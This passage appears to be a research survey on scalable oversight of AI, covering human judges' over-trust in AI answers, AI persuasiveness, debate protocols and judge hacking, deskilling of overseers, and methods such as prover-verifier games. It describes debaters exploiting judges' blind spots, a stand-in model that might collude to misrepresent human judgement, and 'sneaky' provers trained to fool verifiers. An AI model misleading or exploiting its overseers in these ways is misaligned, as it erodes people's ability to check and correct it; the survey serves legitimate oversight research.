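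People were more confident in the system's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research had some value. But many explained that they had found nothing to contradict the system and took this as support, which it is, though usually very little. If 20 minutes of searching would expose a wrong answer one time in ten and would never seem to refute a right one, someone who starts 75 per cent sure and finds nothing should end up 77 per cent sure.

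Half the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. The list made no significant difference, as participants who had it got 73 per cent of the test questions right and the others got 74 per cent. Both groups would have done about as well by accepting all of GPT-4's answers. For the 12 test questions that GPT-4 had got wrong, experts thought that only 39 per cent of its research questions would lead a layperson towards the right answer.

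Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with a model had beaten both people and the model alone. On factual questions, people did best when they didn't talk to the model at all, and worse the longer they talked. They may have answered when they knew the answer and accepted the model's when they didn't. (Harder questions probably also led to longer conversations.)

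This strategy raises accuracy without any real checking. If a model answers 75 of 100 questions correctly and a person knows the right answers to eight of the 25 it misses, together they score 83. Once a better model knows those eight as well, the person adds nothing and is no better than before at noticing the model's remaining mistakes.

An opponent may reduce this bias. In a preliminary experiment with 192 people, those who only talked to a model were right 69 per cent of the time, significantly less often than the model alone, which was right 75 per cent of the time. Others first read the model's arguments for both answers, and they were right 73 per cent of the time. Reading both arguments gave no overall advantage, but in the longer version of the paper, Recchia and colleagues (2025) report that it improved accuracy on the questions the model had got wrong, which are the ones where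 oversight matters.

When they published, Recchia and colleagues knew of no test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a frontier model that gave and defended its own answer. The 507-person experiment in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* doesn't make this comparison, because the researchers told the consultant which answer to defend.

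### Persuasion by the paragraph

The participants in Recchia's study trusted a system that made no special effort to persuade them. Training on people's approval may make wrong answers more convincing, as *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* suggested. AI systems are also already very good at persuading people.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with 56 elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. Each persuader discussed a British policy question by text with a member of the public, who rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The debaters had chosen the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. They shifted people's ratings by 8.3 points on average, and the AI systems shifted ratings by 4.6 points more.

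Forty-three of the debaters then trained for about eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI system and see what it would have said in their place. They began to write longer messages with more factual claims but did not become significantly more persuasive. The system normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters.

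The word limits that kept Bob from overwhelming a model judge may therefore also protect human judges, but those judges would still face an opponent as persuasive as a coached champion.

These conversations don't show that AI systems can make a judge believe something false. They were about policies, so there were no established correct answers, and nobody argued the other side. In a debate, both sides would be equally persuasive, and the effects might cancel out. But they may not on questions where the false answer sounds better to most people. Knowing more about the issue helps only a little. The AI systems' lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more.

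### Selecting and training judges

One reply is to find better judges. In a 2018 talk, Amanda Askell, then working on debate at OpenAI, suggested as a speculative hypothesis that there may be a threshold of "rationality and goodness" above which debate improves people's judgement and below which it makes it worse. Suppose a judge dislikes being biased and corrects a bias when a debater points it out. Her verdicts then reward debaters for pointing out biases, and the next round of debate is better. If she instead rewards whoever flatters her prejudices, debaters learn to do that, and her later verdicts get worse.

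Majority voting shows how sharp such a threshold can be. If the 101 independent judges in the table were each right 40 per cent of the time instead of 60, their majority would be right 2 per cent of the time instead of 98. The same person may be above the threshold on questions about leases and below it on questions about surgery. A systematic error in effect puts most people below the threshold on some type of question, and debaters who want to win have a reason to steer the argument towards questions of that type.

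Askell compared the judges she hoped to find to superforecasters, people who consistently predict more accurately than others. She wanted social scientists to find out whether some people are reliably better at judging debates, whether others can learn to be, and whether the skill carries over from one topic to another. She and Geoffrey Irving made the wider case for involving social scientists in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019).

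A useful test needs questions with a known answer and a tempting false one, and debaters who know much more than the judge. In an early trial, two people could see a photograph of a dog, and one of them lied about what it showed. The judge saw a blank screen, and the debaters could reveal only a single pixel at the end. Askell said judges did fairly well. But a debate about a photograph raises few of the problems of a legal or scientific argument, and she left open whether people who judge the first well would also judge the second well.

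Training can also reduce random error without correcting the misconceptions that judges share. Liu and colleagues recommend checklists and explicit criteria, which have made decisions more consistent between courtroom judges. But if every judge of a debate has the same misconception and the checklist doesn't mention it, they will all agree on the wrong verdict.

### Letting a debater overrule the judge

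Irving proposed another reply in a 2025 post for UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. He assumed that people answer at most a small fraction ε of questions wrongly and that nobody knows which ones. In the debate, Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may declare some of the judge's answers unreliable and replace them with any he likes, for up to a fraction ε of possible questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only when she has an argument that would survive that many errors, wherever they were.

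Suppose Alice argues that the bakery owner won't have to pay for the roof, and her only argument is that a leaking old roof counts as "fair wear and tear". The owner finds this obvious, but Bob knows that laypeople tend to get such questions wrong, so he overrules the owner. Alice then needs a separate argument, such as one based on another clause that makes the landlord repair the structure.

A commenter on the post pointed out that this might make it nearly impossible for Alice to win. The questions relevant to one lease are a tiny fraction of the questions a person could be asked, so if Bob chooses which answers to overrule after he hears the topic, he can overrule everything the owner says about her lease. Alice then loses even when she is right.

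How serious this is depends on which set of questions the fraction is measured over, and Irving acknowledged that he had not settled this. Everyday questions are a poor choice for another reason. If people get 1 per cent of ten million everyday questions wrong, they make 100,000 errors. Trained debaters might always end up on the same 5,000 strange questions, and if all of those were among the errors, a judge who is right 99 per cent of the time in ordinary life would be wrong in every debate.

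Developers could instead count only the questions on which debates actually end. They can observe these questions, but they would have to assume that people get nearly all of them right, and the debaters have a strong incentive to make that assumption false.

Bob can't write out in advance every answer he would overrule, so Irving suggested freezing a copy of him, called Cliff, at the start. Whenever the judge answers a question, Cliff decides whether to reject her answer, and the software then resets him so that he can't adapt to the debate. Sampling questions at random shows whether he rejects too many answers. This takes few resources to run, but Cliff would need to have worked out a great deal about the subject before the debate began.

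Nobody can measure ε directly without an answer key. One suggestion in the discussion was to compare ordinary answers with those of larger expert teams who have more time. Another was to raise ε until the system stops being useful and then lower it a little. The safety margin would then depend on how large an ε developers can accept while keeping the system useful. The person who suggested this admitted it was not a great option.

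### Juries

*Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols* (June 2026), by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, addresses the same problem. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk. A trick that works on accountants may not work on nurses, so a debater who has to convince both has fewer tricks to choose from.

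Diversity matters here because a jury of similar people is close to the last column of the table of majorities. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, voting in small groups helped people, but adding model judges brought no significant gain. Discussion can do harm when the judges are similar. On such panels, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up more often than a lone judge with the wrong answer corrected it, even when the one who was right had been more confident. On diverse panels, lone judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up right ones.

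Even a diverse jury may fail if a new system argues in terms that no human has studied, because the same misleading argument may then fool jurors with different expertise, such as accountants and nurses.

### What the safety case takes for granted

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In 2025 UK AISI sketched one for an AI system that is trained by debate and then does research inside an AI company. The system works in a data centre with no outside connection, is not extremely superhuman, and gets no questions that depend on value judgements. No single mistake can do much damage there, and training continues while the system is in use.

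The sketch treats random errors as harmless because they should average out during training, but it needs to assume that two kinds of systematic error are limited. The first is systematic error in people's answers to the final sub-questions. The second is any systematic difference between those answers and the answers of the model that stands in for people during training. The second assumption could fail if the stand-in deliberately misrepresented people's judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system being trained.

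UK AISI suggests using trial debates as evidence for the first assumption. In mathematics, researchers can compare people's verdicts with known answers, but people may do worse on questions without known answers. On those questions, researchers can check only whether the verdicts look reasonable and whether people fall for known biases. It is also unclear how much systematic error is acceptable.

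In the studies by Liu and Carro, judges who had read a debate were wrong more than 40% of the time. But neither study was about AI research, and the judges in both had to settle a whole dispute, whereas in the sketch they would judge only one small part of it.

Some false arguments would succeed even if people answered every final sub-question correctly. A debater could give "safe" different meanings in different parts of an argument, and a judge who sees only one part would not notice. Cross-examination catches this kind of inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate, the sketch's intended method, does not.

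UK AISI expects good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and it does not think anyone could make a strong argument of this kind with current techniques. The sketch also includes a second copy of the system, which advises the developers. UK AISI lists the risk that people will rely on this copy too much and get worse at their own work.

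## Do people lose the ability to judge once AI systems do the work?

UK AISI's fear that people will lean on an AI adviser and get worse at their own work is one case of a general argument about oversight:

1. A judge needs some expertise in a subject to check an AI system's work on it.
2. People gain expertise through practice and lose it when they stop practising.
3. When an AI system takes over the work, people practise less.
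4. They therefore become worse at checking, and the more work the system can do, the less practice they get.

*The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of drafting them herself. She may lose her ability to notice what a contract leaves out. A reviewer needs that ability more than most skills, because nothing on the page points to an omission.

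The theory of debate suggests that a judge may need only a fixed level of ability. Deskilling would still matter, because a judge who is above that level today could fall below it. Deskilling could also undermine sandwiching experiments, in which experts check answers that non-experts reach with an AI's help. If the property lawyers marking the answers had forgotten how to read a lease, nobody could tell whether the bakery owners were right.

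People can gain expertise without practice, as Harry Collins did when he became fluent in physics by talking to physicists. But someone can be fluent in a field without being competent to check work in it.

Deskilling can mean that an expert loses a skill or that a newcomer never acquires it, and researchers need different evidence for each. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, writes the change in a person's ability as

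ΔK = K₁ − K₀,

where K₀ is how well she works without AI before a period of using it, and K₁ is how well she works without AI afterwards. An expert who loses skill has a negative ΔK. A newcomer's ΔK may be positive, since she learns something, but smaller than it would have been without AI. Researchers can detect that loss only by comparing her with people who learned without AI. An employer may not notice it for years, because older colleagues are still there to catch the mistakes.

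### Doctors who got used to help

The best-known evidence about experts comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through a patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) summarises a study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021. The researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before the system arrived with those that doctors still did without it in the three months after.

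Before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 per cent of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies each, and they had 28 years' experience on average. One possible explanation is that doctors get used to waiting for the system to mark the screen. In an earlier eye-tracking study that Zhou cites, people's eyes travelled less far across the screen when an AI system was marking it.

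The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The later patients included more men and more people under sedation. The researchers adjusted for such differences but could not rule out others. Zhou adds that the researchers did not report how long the doctors spent looking, which could affect how much they found. The average number of adenomas per colonoscopy also fell, but not significantly, and the number of advanced adenomas hardly changed. Budzyń and his co-authors call their own work "hypothesis-generating" in a reply to letters about the study (the reply appears alongside van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues, 2025, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*).

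A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI system, while they used it and after they gave it up. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across:

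| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors did significantly better with the system on. Neither group ended up significantly better or worse than it had started.

The two studies may not conflict. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI in other colonoscopies when researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss may come from a habit that wears off when doctors stop using AI. The experienced Norwegian doctors also got no benefit from the system, so perhaps they never came to rely on it. The Norwegian trial could also have missed a real loss, since its margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent.

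Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied 4,712 patients at a hospital that had put an AI system in half of its colonoscopy rooms. Over three years, adenoma detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas got better. But ordinary learning over those years could have hidden a loss of skill from using AI.

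These results make a large and lasting loss of judgment among experienced doctors look less likely, but they don't rule out a temporary loss while doctors are using AI. Even a temporary loss would harm oversight, because a judge has to notice the system's mistakes while using it.

### People who learn with AI

The evidence about newcomers is stronger, because researchers have run randomised experiments. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports one with nearly a thousand pupils at a high school in Turkey. About fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some pupils practised without AI, some had a chatbot much like ChatGPT, and others had a version of it that gave hints instead of solutions. All then took an exam without AI.

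Pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 per cent higher on the mathematics practice problems than pupils without AI, but 17 per cent lower on the exam. Pupils with the hint-giving version scored 127 per cent higher in practice and did not do detectably worse on the exam. Knowledge at Wharton reports that pupils who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, so they may have become less aware of their limits.

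Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar experiment with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a software library for making a program do several things at once. More than half had been programming for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes for two small tasks, and half of them had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution. All of them then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

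Anthropic's *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026) reports that the group with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without one averaged 67 per cent. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points than 17. The assistant saved about two minutes on average, but this difference was not statistically significant.

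Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Four participants who kept asking it to find and fix their errors averaged 24 per cent, the lowest score of any group, and took the longest. Seven others, who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors, averaged 65 per cent. These groups are tiny, and people chose how to work, so the seven may have been better or keener learners. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what anyone would remember a year later.

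Other results are mixed. Fan describes trials by Liu and colleagues with 1,222 participants, who did worse without AI after they had used it. But in a supervised experiment with 211 people by Contractor and Reyes, access to an assistant raised later unaided scores, and most of the gain remained after a week. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with an AI system did better in later colonoscopies than doctors who trained without one. Their study was retrospective and included only six doctors.

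Some evidence also comes from everyday use. Fan cites an analysis of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. After ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily do for them. Their scores fell on supervised tests and rose on unsupervised ones. FutureEd notes that this analysis, a working paper from June 2026, has not yet been peer reviewed.

Fan concludes that no study so far supports a claim of harm or benefit to whole populations. The experiments that measure ability are small, and the large datasets on AI use mostly don't measure it.

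### From doing the work to checking it

Most of these tests measured how well people do a task, not how well they check work done by others or by a chatbot. The Turkish pupils, for example, had to solve problems in their exam but not find mistakes in a chatbot's solutions. A pupil who has forgotten how to solve an equation can still check a proposed answer by plugging it in, but she would find it much harder to check a claim that there are no other solutions.

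Finding adenomas is closer to judging an AI system, because when the system marks nothing, the doctor has to decide whether there is really nothing there. Suppose the system finds 90 of every 100 adenomas and the doctor on her own finds 70, including seven of the ten that the system misses. Together they find 97. If her skill declines and she finds only 50 on her own, including five of those ten, together they find 95. The combined result falls by only two percentage points, so a hospital that recorded nothing else could easily overlook that she now catches half of the system's misses instead of 70 per cent.

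Even so, the Polish study measured colonoscopies with the system switched off. A doctor who knows she is working without the system might search more carefully, or less carefully, than she does when it is on.

Shen and Tamkin come closest to measuring the ability to check an AI system's work, because they chose their questions with oversight in mind. The quiz covered concepts, reading code and debugging (finding out why a program goes wrong). The gap between the two groups was widest on debugging. They think people without the assistant ran into more errors and learned by fixing them. The gap was smallest on reading code, which a judge also needs to do. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, and with 26 people in each group it is only suggestive.

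None of these experiments directly tested whether people lose the ability to judge AI systems' work. A direct test would have people work with or without AI for some months, then give them AI-written work containing known mistakes and count how many they find.

### Can people practise checking instead?

One reply to the deskilling argument is that judges can practise checking itself. A lawyer who no longer drafts contracts may review ten a day instead of two, and so get more practice at reviewing. In a debate, she would practise deciding final sub-questions, which is the skill that debate requires of a judge. Van de Sande and colleagues argue similarly that when a system reliably takes over part of a colonoscopy, doctors can focus on other parts, such as making sure that the camera has seen the whole bowel lining. They call this skill reallocation and consider it harmful only if hospitals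 fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the system is unavailable or wrong.

An experiment with programmers gives some reason to doubt that people can still judge work once AI systems do it. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a variant of noughts and crosses. Half used an AI agent that edited their code directly. The others had a chatbot that supplied only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the program themselves. The researchers then asked each student about the code they had just submitted. Students with the agent built better games but understood their code much less well.

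Among students who used the agent, those who approved its changes file by file answered 78 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with 62 per cent for those who accepted the changes without looking. But even the careful reviewers scored below the average of the students who wrote their own code. Only seven students reviewed this carefully, and they had scored higher on an earlier web programming test, so the reviewing itself may not account for the whole difference.

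This was everyday reviewing. Nobody had told the students that questions would follow, and they could see on the screen whether the game worked. The experiment doesn't show how well deliberate practice at checking would work, where a person looks for errors and then finds out which ones she missed.

Reviewers also need errors to find if they are to practise deliberately. If a system is right 99 times in 100 and a reviewer checks 50 pieces of its work a day, she will meet a real error about once every two days, and if she misses it she may never know. Her employer could plant five more errors each day and tell her afterwards which ones she missed. This would give the employer a measure of her skill and give her daily practice, though only on the kinds of error that somebody had thought to plant.

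Without an arrangement like this, people may do less checking as well as less of the work. *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026) surveyed software engineers, who reported that when they worked with AI, they stepped through code with a debugger less often and reviewed less of their colleagues' code. The paper interprets the drop in reviewing as a sign that engineers trust AI-written code more than code that people write. These are the engineers' own impressions, and they could have read more of the AI system's code while reading less of their colleagues'.

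### Regular work without AI

The other remedy is to keep doing some of the work unaided. The World Economic Forum article compares this to the requirement that pilots regularly fly without the autopilot, and argues that employers should require such practice instead of relying on good intentions. Van de Sande and colleagues propose scheduled periods in which doctors work without the AI system, on patients or in simulations. They also want hospitals to record doctors' results with and without AI separately, because a combined figure hides the loss of skill.

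If the system really helps, some patients will be worse off when doctors practise without it. Zhou cites a review of 44 randomised trials in which doctors found adenomas in 44.7 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7 per cent without. On those figures, doctors working without AI would miss adenomas in about eight more patients per hundred. The real difference may be smaller. Budzyń and his co-authors suggest that doctors in the trials' unaided groups may already have lost some skill, which would exaggerate the benefit of AI, and Zhou's own hospital tried a system for three months and saw no benefit. Doctors could practise on simulations without putting patients at risk, but simulations may not keep them as sharp as real cases do.

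People may also ignore a rule against using AI. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 per cent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, 25 per cent still did despite strict warnings. The students in Balepur's experiment recognised that they understood their code less well when they used the agent, but they preferred it because it was quick and easy.

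Nobody has yet shown how much unaided practice a judge needs to keep her skill. Such practice can at best preserve her ability to decide the kinds of question she could already decide. No mathematician could stay in practice at proving results like those in OpenAI's manuscripts, because none had proved them before.

### What EU law requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act makes two parties responsible for an overseer's competence. Article 14 mainly requires developers to design high-risk systems that people can understand and override, and Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose competent overseers.

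A loan officer who has approved an AI system's recommendations for five years may no longer be able to tell when to override it, even if the system meets Article 14 in full, with clear warnings and an override button. Her bank might then be in breach of Article 26, which requires it to keep a competent person in the role for as long as it uses the system. But neither article sets a test of competence or requires regular work without AI. The World Economic Forum article criticizes the Act for largely assuming that the relationship between people's competence and the machine's capability is stable.

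According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as the bank's credit decisions. The law firm VdA gives the date as 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI systems that are built into products or serve as their safety components. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* says the new dates apply to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain both articles.

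The delay gives employers more time to prepare, but some of the information they need will become harder to get. A bank that is about to introduce an AI system can still measure how well its loan officers judge applications without one. Once the officers have worked with the system for a year, it will be too late to measure how skilled they were before it arrived.

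## How could AI systems be trained to teach the people who judge them?

Practice without AI won't give a judge ideas she never had, and when a system's argument depends on such an idea, the system may be the only teacher available. Training the system on her approval does little to make it teach her well, because she can approve of an answer without learning anything from it. Teaching-style training instead rewards the system for how well a learner judges or performs after a lesson.

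A simple version goes like this:

1. The learner reads some claims and says, without help, which are true.
2. The AI system teaches her, without knowing which claims will come up next.
3. She judges a new set of claims, again without help.
4. The developers reward the system with her accuracy in the second test minus her accuracy in the first.

Suppose the bakery owner judges 40 claims about what lease clauses mean and gets 24 right, or 60 per cent. After a lesson on how leases define their terms, she gets 30 out of 40 new claims right, or 75 per cent. The system's reward is 0.75 − 0.60 = 0.15.

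In the debate about the roof, Bob's reward depended on one verdict. Once the owner had read the word "tiles", whether she could find the next such definition herself didn't affect his reward. A teacher would get no reward for telling her the answer about the roof, because the second test is about other clauses.

This training requires an answer key. Developers can reward a debater for winning a judge's verdict on a question nobody has settled, but they can't calculate a learner's accuracy without knowing which claims are true. They would have to train the teacher on settled questions and hope that it also taught well on unsettled ones.

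One learner's gain is also very noisy. With 40 claims in each test, the standard error of the difference is about 10 percentage points, so the owner's 15-point gain could easily be luck. Developers would need to average over many learners, and most researchers have used AI models instead of people as the learners.

### Grading an explanation by its pupil

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) measures explanations by how much they help a learner, but doesn't use that measure to train the system that gives them. Student models learn to predict a teacher's decisions from past examples. Some students also see an explanation with each example during training, but none see explanations during the test. The explanations are scored by how much better the students who saw them predict new decisions than the students who didn't.

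They compare this to an applicant who studies a university's past admissions decisions. If the committee explains each decision, she should get better at predicting the next one. She would learn nothing from being told that the committee had received too many applications.

Removing the explanations during the test prevents a simple form of cheating. Suppose a teacher explains its verdicts on film reviews by highlighting words, and always highlights the first word of a negative review and the second word of a positive one. A student who could see the highlighting during the test could predict every verdict without understanding any of the reviews, but this trick wouldn't work on reviews with no highlighting.

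In one experiment, whether explanations helped a student model depended on how it used them. The explanations were passages in film reviews that human experts had marked as supporting the reviews' verdicts. A student trained on 600 reviews without the marks predicted 75.5 per cent of new verdicts correctly. When the researchers trained it to concentrate on the marked passages, it got 81.5 per cent right, slightly more than with 1,200 unmarked reviews. Training it to predict the passages as a separate task gave no improvement with 600 reviews.

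This measures agreement with the teacher rather than accuracy. If a teacher is wrong about 10 per cent of reviews, a student who copies it perfectly scores 100 per cent and has learned all its mistakes. That prepares a judge poorly, because a judge most needs to notice where the system is wrong.

In *Learning to Scaffold*, Fernandes, Treviso and colleagues (2022) trained a teacher model's explanations, using how much student models learned from them as the training signal. On three language and image tasks, students given these explanations predicted the teacher's decisions significantly better than students given explanations from earlier methods. The explanations were also closer to the ones people would give, although the goal had been to help models.

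### Teachers who get the answer first

Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) applied the idea to current language models in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. Developers often train a model to solve hard problems and then train other models on its written reasoning. Cetin and colleagues argue that this rewards the wrong skill, since a good schoolteacher doesn't have to discover theorems. They gave their teacher model each problem with its correct solution, so it only had to explain how to get from one to the other.

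Its reward has two parts:

reward = student's confidence in the correct solution after reading the explanation − λ × student's surprise at the explanation,

where λ is a fixed weight. The confidence comes from the probabilities the student model gives to the words of the solution. The surprise is the difference between the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each word of the explanation, when the student has seen only the question and the explanation so far.

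Suppose the problem is to find the range of x⁴ + 4x² + 4. The teacher could write "the range is everything from 4 upwards", and the student would be almost certain of the solution but no better at solving other problems. The surprise term penalises this, because nothing in the question would lead the student to expect that sentence. The teacher would do better to rewrite the expression as (x² + 2)², point out that x² is never negative, and conclude that the smallest value is 2², or 4. The student could have written each of these steps after reading the one before.

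Both parts of the reward combine the average score across all the words with the score of the worst single word. With the average alone, a long explanation of mostly easy steps could score well despite one incomprehensible leap.

The researchers then trained students on the teacher's explanations and tested them alone on three sets of mathematics and science questions. These are the students' average scores, along with those of students trained on reasoning written by much larger models for the same 17,000 or so problems:

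| Student | Before training | After reasoning from larger models | After the teacher's explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 39.2% | 46.6% | 49.5% |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.2% | 71.5% | 73.2% |

The teacher had only 7 billion parameters, so in the second row it was much smaller than its student. Evidently, a teacher that already has the solutions doesn't need to be more capable than the learner. This is an encouraging sign that teaching is a separate skill. In oversight, however, the system knows more than the judge, and nobody can give it a correct solution to explain on the questions that matter most. If developers gave it its own answer instead, they would reward it for making that answer seem natural.

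The reward also differs from the simple version at the start of this section, because the student could see the explanation during training. The researchers measured what students could do without it only after training.

Replacing the student with a person would be very expensive. The main training run had 125 steps with 1,024 explanations each, or 128,000 in total. If a person needed half an hour to study each explanation and take a test, the run would take 64,000 hours, or about 32 years of full-time work. Developers will therefore have to use models as stand-ins for most of the training, and check on a much smaller scale whether people learn from the same explanations.

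One informal proposal is to skip the separate exam and reward a strong model for improving a weaker model's work. The weaker model drafts an answer, the strong one comments, and the weaker one revises. The strong model's reward is the improvement from the first draft to the second, so it gets no reward for just praising the draft. It could dictate the right answer, but the developers can test for this by showing its comments to a third, even weaker model. If that model can now solve the problem too, the comments probably gave too much away.

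Somebody or something still has to grade the two drafts. If the grader overrates long answers, the strong model will learn to tell the weaker one to write more.

### Answers that a weaker checker can follow

Developers could also leave the judge as she is and train the system to write answers she can check. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers did this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. The paper calls an answer legible if people can follow it well enough to notice any mistakes.

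The researchers first trained a model only to get the right answers. It became good at this, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People were given 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was correct. They judged the model's solutions reliably before training, but became slower and less accurate as training went on.

In the alternative, two language models play a game. The smaller one, the verifier, scores how likely a solution is to be correct. The larger one, the prover, plays one of two roles, chosen at random. The "helpful" prover should write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and the "sneaky" prover should write wrong solutions that the verifier accepts. A round goes like this:

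1. The researchers train the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. They use solutions from the original model and from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes several solutions to a problem in its assigned role, and the verifier scores them.
3. A solution that scores below average gets a reward of −1, whatever the role.
4. A solution that scores above average earns its score if it suits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't.
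5. Once the sneaky prover's wrong solutions are as convincing as the helpful prover's right ones, the researchers start a new round.

The helpful prover became more accurate over the rounds, and people could judge its solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, its solutions were as legible as the original model's and much more often correct. But it was still less accurate than the model trained only on right answers, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

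The method worked when the verifier was trained with between roughly a thousandth and a sixtieth of the computing power used to train the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers whose solutions were hard to follow. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to follow, and the verifier did not become harder to fool. The researchers suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, though they can't rule out that poorly chosen training settings were the cause. A judge can therefore be much weaker than the system it judges, but not arbitrarily weak, at least on arithmetic that a schoolchild could do.

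The people in this experiment received no training, and their verdicts improved because the solutions became clearer. The small verifier, however, was trained in each round on the sneaky prover's latest deceptive solutions, along with the right answers. New sneaky provers generally needed more training to fool it in later rounds than in earlier ones. Training systems for legibility would therefore also produce convincing errors, already marked, that human judges could practise on. In a pilot study, people found it harder to spot the sneaky prover's mistakes in later rounds, but Kirchner and colleagues warn that this study had design flaws.

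### A guidebook for the judge

A legible answer may still depend on facts the judge has never learned. In imitative generalisation, an approach developed by Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano, the AI system supplies background knowledge that people use to judge. In an interview with Filan (2021), Barnes discussed how the approach could support debate.

Suppose people want to label new photographs of dogs by breed but don't know the breeds themselves. They have some photographs that are already labelled, and in these every husky is standing on snow. An ordinary image classifier trained on them might learn that a white background means "husky" and then mislabel a husky on grass, because nothing in its training data would show that the rule was wrong.

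Imitative generalisation searches instead for a written guide, z, that people can use. It picks the guide with the highest value of

log P(z) + the sum of log P(label | photograph, z) over the labelled photographs.

P(z) is how plausible people find the guide before they see the labels. The other probability is how likely people think a label is, given the photograph and the guide. One guide might say that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, and another that any dog on snow is a husky. Both fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the sum is the same for each. But people might find the description of the dog a thousand times more plausible than the rule about snow, so the search picks the description. People then use it to label the new photographs, and a model learns to copy their answers.

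People couldn't rate every guide the search considers, so other models learn to predict people's ratings. The final answers should resemble what people would say if they had learned from all the data themselves.

As in the method of Pruthi and colleagues, the guide scores well if it helps people answer known cases correctly. But people keep it open while they judge the new cases, so it helps them while they have it but may not teach them to judge without it. The plausibility term also filters out rules that fit the known cases for bad reasons. Debaters could then appeal to the guide when a dispute depends on knowledge the judge lacks, or help her find the relevant part if the guide is too long to read.

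It remains a research proposal, and its weak point is that it relies on the judge's sense of what is plausible. Most people can see that breeds don't depend on the weather, but they would find it much harder to judge the plausibility of a thousand connected claims about an unfamiliar part of biology. People's first impressions of such claims are often wrong, which is partly why science exists. Some knowledge may also be impossible to put into words, so researchers have considered replacing part of the guide with a neural network whose components have labels, such as "detects pointed ears". People would then have to judge whether the labels are right.

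### A model that explains itself

A judge may also want to learn about the AI system itself rather than the subject it is discussing. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should help its user form a more accurate picture of it through conversation. The model would keep track of what she knows and where she is confused, and offer explanations she hadn't asked for. Most interpretability research examines a model's internal workings without the model's help.

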